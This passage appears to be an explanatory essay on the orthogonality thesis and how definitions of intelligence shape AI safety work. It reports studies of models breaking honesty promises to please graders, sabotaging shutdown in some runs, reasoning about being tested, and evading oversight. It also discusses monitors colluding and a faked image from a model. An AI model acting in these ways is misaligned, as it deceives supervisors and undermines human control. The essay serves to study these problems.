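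If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, it seems almost obvious that a system can become more intelligent without wanting anything better, because choosing good goals isn't part of intelligence. A reader who thinks that intelligence includes good judgement about what to want has much less reason to accept this claim.

The third step requires more than skill at one task. A chess program that only chooses moves has no use for money or electricity, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to plan in the wider world, where those resources could help it win.

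### Two senses of one word

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) see a flaw in that wider planning. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything a human mind can do and more, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. They accept both premises on these readings, but consider the argument invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

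Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Both ideas require it to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a system capable of this would never consider that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than Go.

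Cannon posted a summary, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, on LessWrong to invite corrections. Two months after the paper came out, the mathematician Olle Häggström gave the most detailed reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could think about whether its goal is a good one, but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the goal it already has. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would judge another goal by whether switching to it would produce more paperclips, and would nearly always find that it would not.

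He also described a case where an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would rewrite that goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The first AI can therefore reflect on its goals and change them, but it is still dangerous until somebody makes it such an offer.

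Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that people do so because they don't know clearly what they want. He may be right, but if models trained on human writing have equally unclear goals, they may not have the fixed final goal that his side of the debate assumes they have.

Häggström concedes that the argument would fail if three things were true: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of the first at about 85%. If that estimate is right, the other two each have a 50% chance, and all three are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 21%. Even if they did hold, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered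 the possibility that the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, in which case a superintelligence might convert human brains into something that feels more of it.

Häggström seems to be right about the logic, and the argument works without the word "intelligence". A system that doesn't care about people is dangerous if it is much better than they are at getting what it pursues in every area that gives it power, even if we call it unwise or not truly intelligent.

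Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against the claim that such a system is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Bostrom's arguments show only that an intelligent system can lack good motives, though people often cite them as if they showed that it probably will. How likely that is depends on how training affects a system's goals, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

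### What training does to goals

The most direct evidence so far concerns reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts its grader will reward, even if its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards helping the user, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to help the user.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders:

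1. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
2. A language model expanded each side of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
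4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

If copies of the model behave differently, and each does what it believes the grader wants, the model is reward-seeking. The documents must describe the grader and another party wanting different things. In early trials with documents about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

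The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
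|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version is far more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. The same trend appeared on average across 14 sets of coding tasks that measured harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the results changed much less during training. In a separate experiment, an open OpenAI model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

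These results give some support to a practical form of the orthogonality thesis. Training that made o3 more capable did not bring its goals closer to what its developers wanted. The results are weaker evidence for the rest of the classic argument. The tests don't show whether o3 pursued reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, or whether it had any goals outside the task. The tested versions had no safety training, so they aren't the model that OpenAI released. Pleasing a grader is also a fairly predictable goal for a system trained by graders, unlike the arbitrary goals in Bostrom's examples.

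Evidence on whether AI systems avoid shutdown is harder to interpret. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, told o3 to solve a series of mathematics problems and to allow itself to be shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that explicitly prioritised the shutdown over the problems, and the sabotage disappeared. That looks more like confusion about priorities than a wish to survive, although a confused system can still cause damage.

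Several researchers are now trying to predict which habits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how natural selection changes a population. Roughly, a trait spreads if the individuals that have it leave more offspring, and in reinforcement learning reward takes the place of offspring. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40%. If training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the model will soon think about the grader in 60% of its attempts, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. In the experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for only 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers helped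 predict whether it would become more or less common, but not exactly by how much.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues extended this kind of analysis in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a company trains a model on a hundred kinds of task, a trick for spreadsheets earns reward in only one of them, while working out what the grader rewards might help in all hundred. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gave a similar result. With enough variety in training, thinking about reward can become dominant even if the model almost never does it at first.

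If the prediction is right, Legg and Hutter's definition is a problematic guide to training. The obvious way to make a system succeed in a wide range of environments is to train it in a wide range of environments, which would also encourage reward-seeking. This link between the definition and reward-seeking is an inference, and the definition may not be the cause. Companies vary their training because it makes models more useful, and they would probably do so under any definition.

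The effect may not occur in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It presumably had much less of this training than o3, which could explain the difference. But the method might also work less well on some models, and one replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

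Apollo Research, which ran the o3 experiments with OpenAI, had turned to this kind of research before it published the results. The *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that Apollo was moving away from testing current models for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and giving priority to studying how trends in training will affect future models. Apollo's reason, that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

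### Thresholds that need no definition

AI companies and governments do much of their safety work without using the word "intelligence". For example, a capability threshold names a dangerous ability and requires extra safeguards once a model has it. Companies revise their thresholds often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the "High" level for weapons if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold that year. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour harmfully on a large scale.

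A company can test for these abilities without deciding whether its model is intelligent. A model that helped a novice make a nerve agent would be just as dangerous if it met none of the field's definitions of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly points out that research on AI behaviour and risk goes ahead without the AGI label.

One important exception is Google DeepMind's framework, which has levels for "instrumental reasoning" based on whether a model understands its own situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Bostrom's 2012 paper used almost the same phrase to define intelligence, so the classic argument very probably influenced this threshold. The threshold also led to 16 tests, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Five measure a model's ability to get around oversight, and eleven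 measure its knowledge of its own situation. None of the models they tested came close to a worrying level. This is one of the clearer cases of a definition of intelligence affecting what a laboratory measures for safety.

Laws have mostly relied on an even simpler measure, the amount of computing used in training. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and put its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue, who have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

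A common estimate of training computation is:

Operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion pieces takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The computing used to train a model is easy to count before anyone has tested it, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The model that DeepSeek trained to reason in January 2025 used about 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the result was among the best reasoning models in the world at the time. The EU's law allows for such cases by letting the European Commission also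 designate models below the threshold. Even these laws rely partly on definitions, because the EU's applies only to models that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks.

Governments can also set thresholds. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Officials who disagree about what AGI means could still agree on whether either had happened.

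Most capability thresholds measure only what a model can do, which is their weakness. Burnell and colleagues distinguish this from a system's propensities, or how it tends to behave, such as how readily it takes risks. They left propensities out of DeepMind's taxonomy of mental abilities but called them critical for decisions about releasing a model. Reward-seeking is a propensity, so a model could stay below every threshold for weapons and hacking and still lie to its supervisor whenever it predicts that lying will score well.

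### Safety tests that measured capability

Researchers have also made the opposite mistake of treating general ability as safety. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and used a standard statistical method to combine each model's scores into one capability score. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the models' benchmark results. The researchers then checked how closely results on each safety test correlated with it.

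Scores on many safety tests rose closely with capability. These included ETHICS, which asks a model to judge whether actions are right or wrong, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that people often get wrong. Ratings of which chatbot people prefer also rose with capability. But capable models were not reliably better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and they were no less likely to flatter users by agreeing with them. They scored worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer.

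Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They recommended that safety researchers focus on qualities that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

Müller and Cannon doubted that a system could have moral insight without being motivated by it. The ETHICS result suggests that a language model can learn which actions people consider wrong in the same way that it learns law or chemistry, and Højmark and colleagues' later results suggest that this knowledge doesn't reliably control what the model does. Predicting moral judgements may not count as insight, so the philosophical question remains open, but a company can't rely on a model's moral knowledge as a safeguard.

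A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate closely with capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes about medicines, for example, is safer for patients. But money spent on improving such a score may achieve very little that the company wouldn't have got anyway. The correlation can also change. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful, but three years later more capable models did better on their questions. The most likely reason is that companies had begun training models to give answers that people approve of.

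The clearest consequence of *Safetywashing* was MASK, a test that Ren and others published in March 2025 to measure honesty separately from knowledge. Researchers first prompt a model neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and count how often it contradicts that belief. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. MASK is good evidence that *Safetywashing* changed what its own authors measured, but there is much less evidence that it changed how the large companies choose their safety tests.

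### Wisdom and metacognition

Some researchers would start from wisdom rather than intelligence. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, argued that AI has too little of it. They defined wisdom by its function, which is to handle problems that calculation can't solve because the goals are unclear, the situation is new or the future is too uncertain. People do this partly through metacognition, which here means noticing the limits of their knowledge, considering other people's points of view and choosing a way of thinking that suits the situation.

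Under this definition, a company would test early on whether a model stops when it should. For example, an AI agent that runs a hospital's appointments might get conflicting instructions from two doctors. An ordinary benchmark would score the timetable the agent produces, while a test of wisdom would score whether it noticed the conflict and asked somebody. Failures of this kind probably cause more everyday harm than attempts by AI to seize power, though nobody seems to have measured both.

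Such tests could miss a model that uses its self-knowledge against its overseers. A system that monitors its own thinking may also be better at working out when somebody is testing it. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this, including a model that reasoned it should side with users over graders because the graders would reward that. Anyone who read only its answer would have thought the model wise.

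OpenAI has trained models for something close to this definition. It used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage truthfulness, a willingness to accept correction and "metacognitive transparency", and found improvements on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) made their own scenarios because OpenAI hasn't published its data. They got similar results with a small open OpenAI model, but much weaker ones with two other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

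This is evidence that a laboratory is working on metacognition, but not that a definition of wisdom led it to do so. A practical worry is that if a grader rewards signs of humility, a reward-seeking model will learn to show them, and its developers may be unable to tell during training whether the humility is real.

### Cooperation

Most definitions of intelligence judge a system on its own. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues objected that much of human intelligence developed for living with other people. They wanted AI researchers to study four abilities: understanding what others want, communicating with them, making promises that others can rely on, and building institutions such as rules and markets.

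Suppose two delivery companies use AI to route their vans through the same tunnel. Each AI can save its own vans ten minutes by pushing in, which delays the other company's vans by twenty. If both push in, each company loses ten minutes overall. An ordinary test would give both systems high marks, because pushing in is the best move whatever the other one does, but a cooperative test would fail them because both companies end up worse off.

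Researchers who used this definition would study sooner what happens when many AI systems interact, which matters more as companies use agents to buy, sell and negotiate. But cooperation among machines isn't always good for people. Two pricing systems could cooperate to keep prices high, and an AI that monitors another AI is useless if the two collude. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that cooperative skills could help groups collude against outsiders.

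The idea clearly affected some of DeepMind's research. Several of its researchers helped write the 2020 paper, and in 2021 the company released Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 scenarios that test how agents behave among unfamiliar ones. Dafoe now works at Google DeepMind and helped write its taxonomy, which includes social cognition. The idea may also have changed how Google trains its main language models, but nothing public shows that it did.

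### Separate services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the proposal that does most to weaken the classic argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, and argued that people were wrong to imagine it as one very clever agent. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a bridge, and then stop. The collection would be generally intelligent because it could develop new services for new jobs, but no single service would need a lasting goal.

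This affects the third step in Bostrom's argument. A service that designs one bridge with a fixed budget and then shuts down has little reason to gather resources or prevent people from switching it off. Safety researchers who took Drexler's view would spend less time on the motives of a single system and more on limits, such as what information each service can access, how long it can run and what it may do without permission. They would also ask who uses the services, since a person with bad intentions could direct all of them.

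Testing AI services separately might miss a danger that appears only when somebody connects them. A planning service that calls coding, research and payment services in a loop can behave much like an agent, even if each service looks harmless in its own test. Gwern Branwen gave a reason to expect such systems in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A system that can act for itself is usually more useful than one that waits for a person to approve each step, so customers and competitors push companies towards agents.

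OpenAI has aimed for "highly autonomous" systems since its 2018 charter, and all the leading companies now sell agents built on a single general model. They still use some of the methods Drexler recommends, such as restricting which files an agent can open. But such restrictions are also standard practice in computer security, so their use is poor evidence that he influenced these companies.

### Learning speed

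If intelligence is the ability to learn new skills from little experience, as Chollet proposed, safety testers would need to measure how much practice a model needs to acquire a dangerous ability, as well as what it can already do. A model that can't plan a cyberattack in March might learn to do so in April from a few examples, especially if it keeps learning after its release.

OpenAI came close to doing this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. The retrained model didn't reach the "High" level in either. The reason for the test was practical and didn't depend on Chollet's definition. A company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so it has to consider what they might turn it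 into.

Learning speed is also a problem for laws based on computing power. A system that learns more from the same text needs less computing to reach a given ability, so as AI improves by Chollet's standard, models could become more dangerous without crossing a fixed computing limit. This is an inference from the definition, but DeepSeek's model provides some evidence for it.

A slow learner can be very dangerous if it already knows enough. Chollet's formula for intelligence discounts prior knowledge, but a regulator should count it when assessing risk. A model that has memorised everything published about viruses may score low on his measure and still be able to help somebody make a virus.

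### Paid work

Measuring intelligence by paid work would draw attention first to jobs and wages, especially to the work of AI researchers. This is the only definition regularly used as a safety threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement was a model as useful as giving every one of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both companies chose AI research because AI that can do it could speed up everything else, not because they were trying to define intelligence. The choice doesn't seem to come from OpenAI's charter, since Anthropic made much the same one without it.

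Many dangerous abilities have no market price. Hardly anyone is legally paid to design a pathogen or deceive a supervisor, so a test built from ordinary occupations won't include either. Good work can also hide bad motives. A model that optimizes only for its grader's approval will try hard to satisfy a paying client who can check the result, but it may give a client who can't check something like GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture.

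Jobs also stop being a useful measure once a system does them in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed a different kind of evidence for its higher, "Critical" level. A model would qualify if it let the company make a generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. The company could check this by timing its own progress, regardless of what work its researchers still did.
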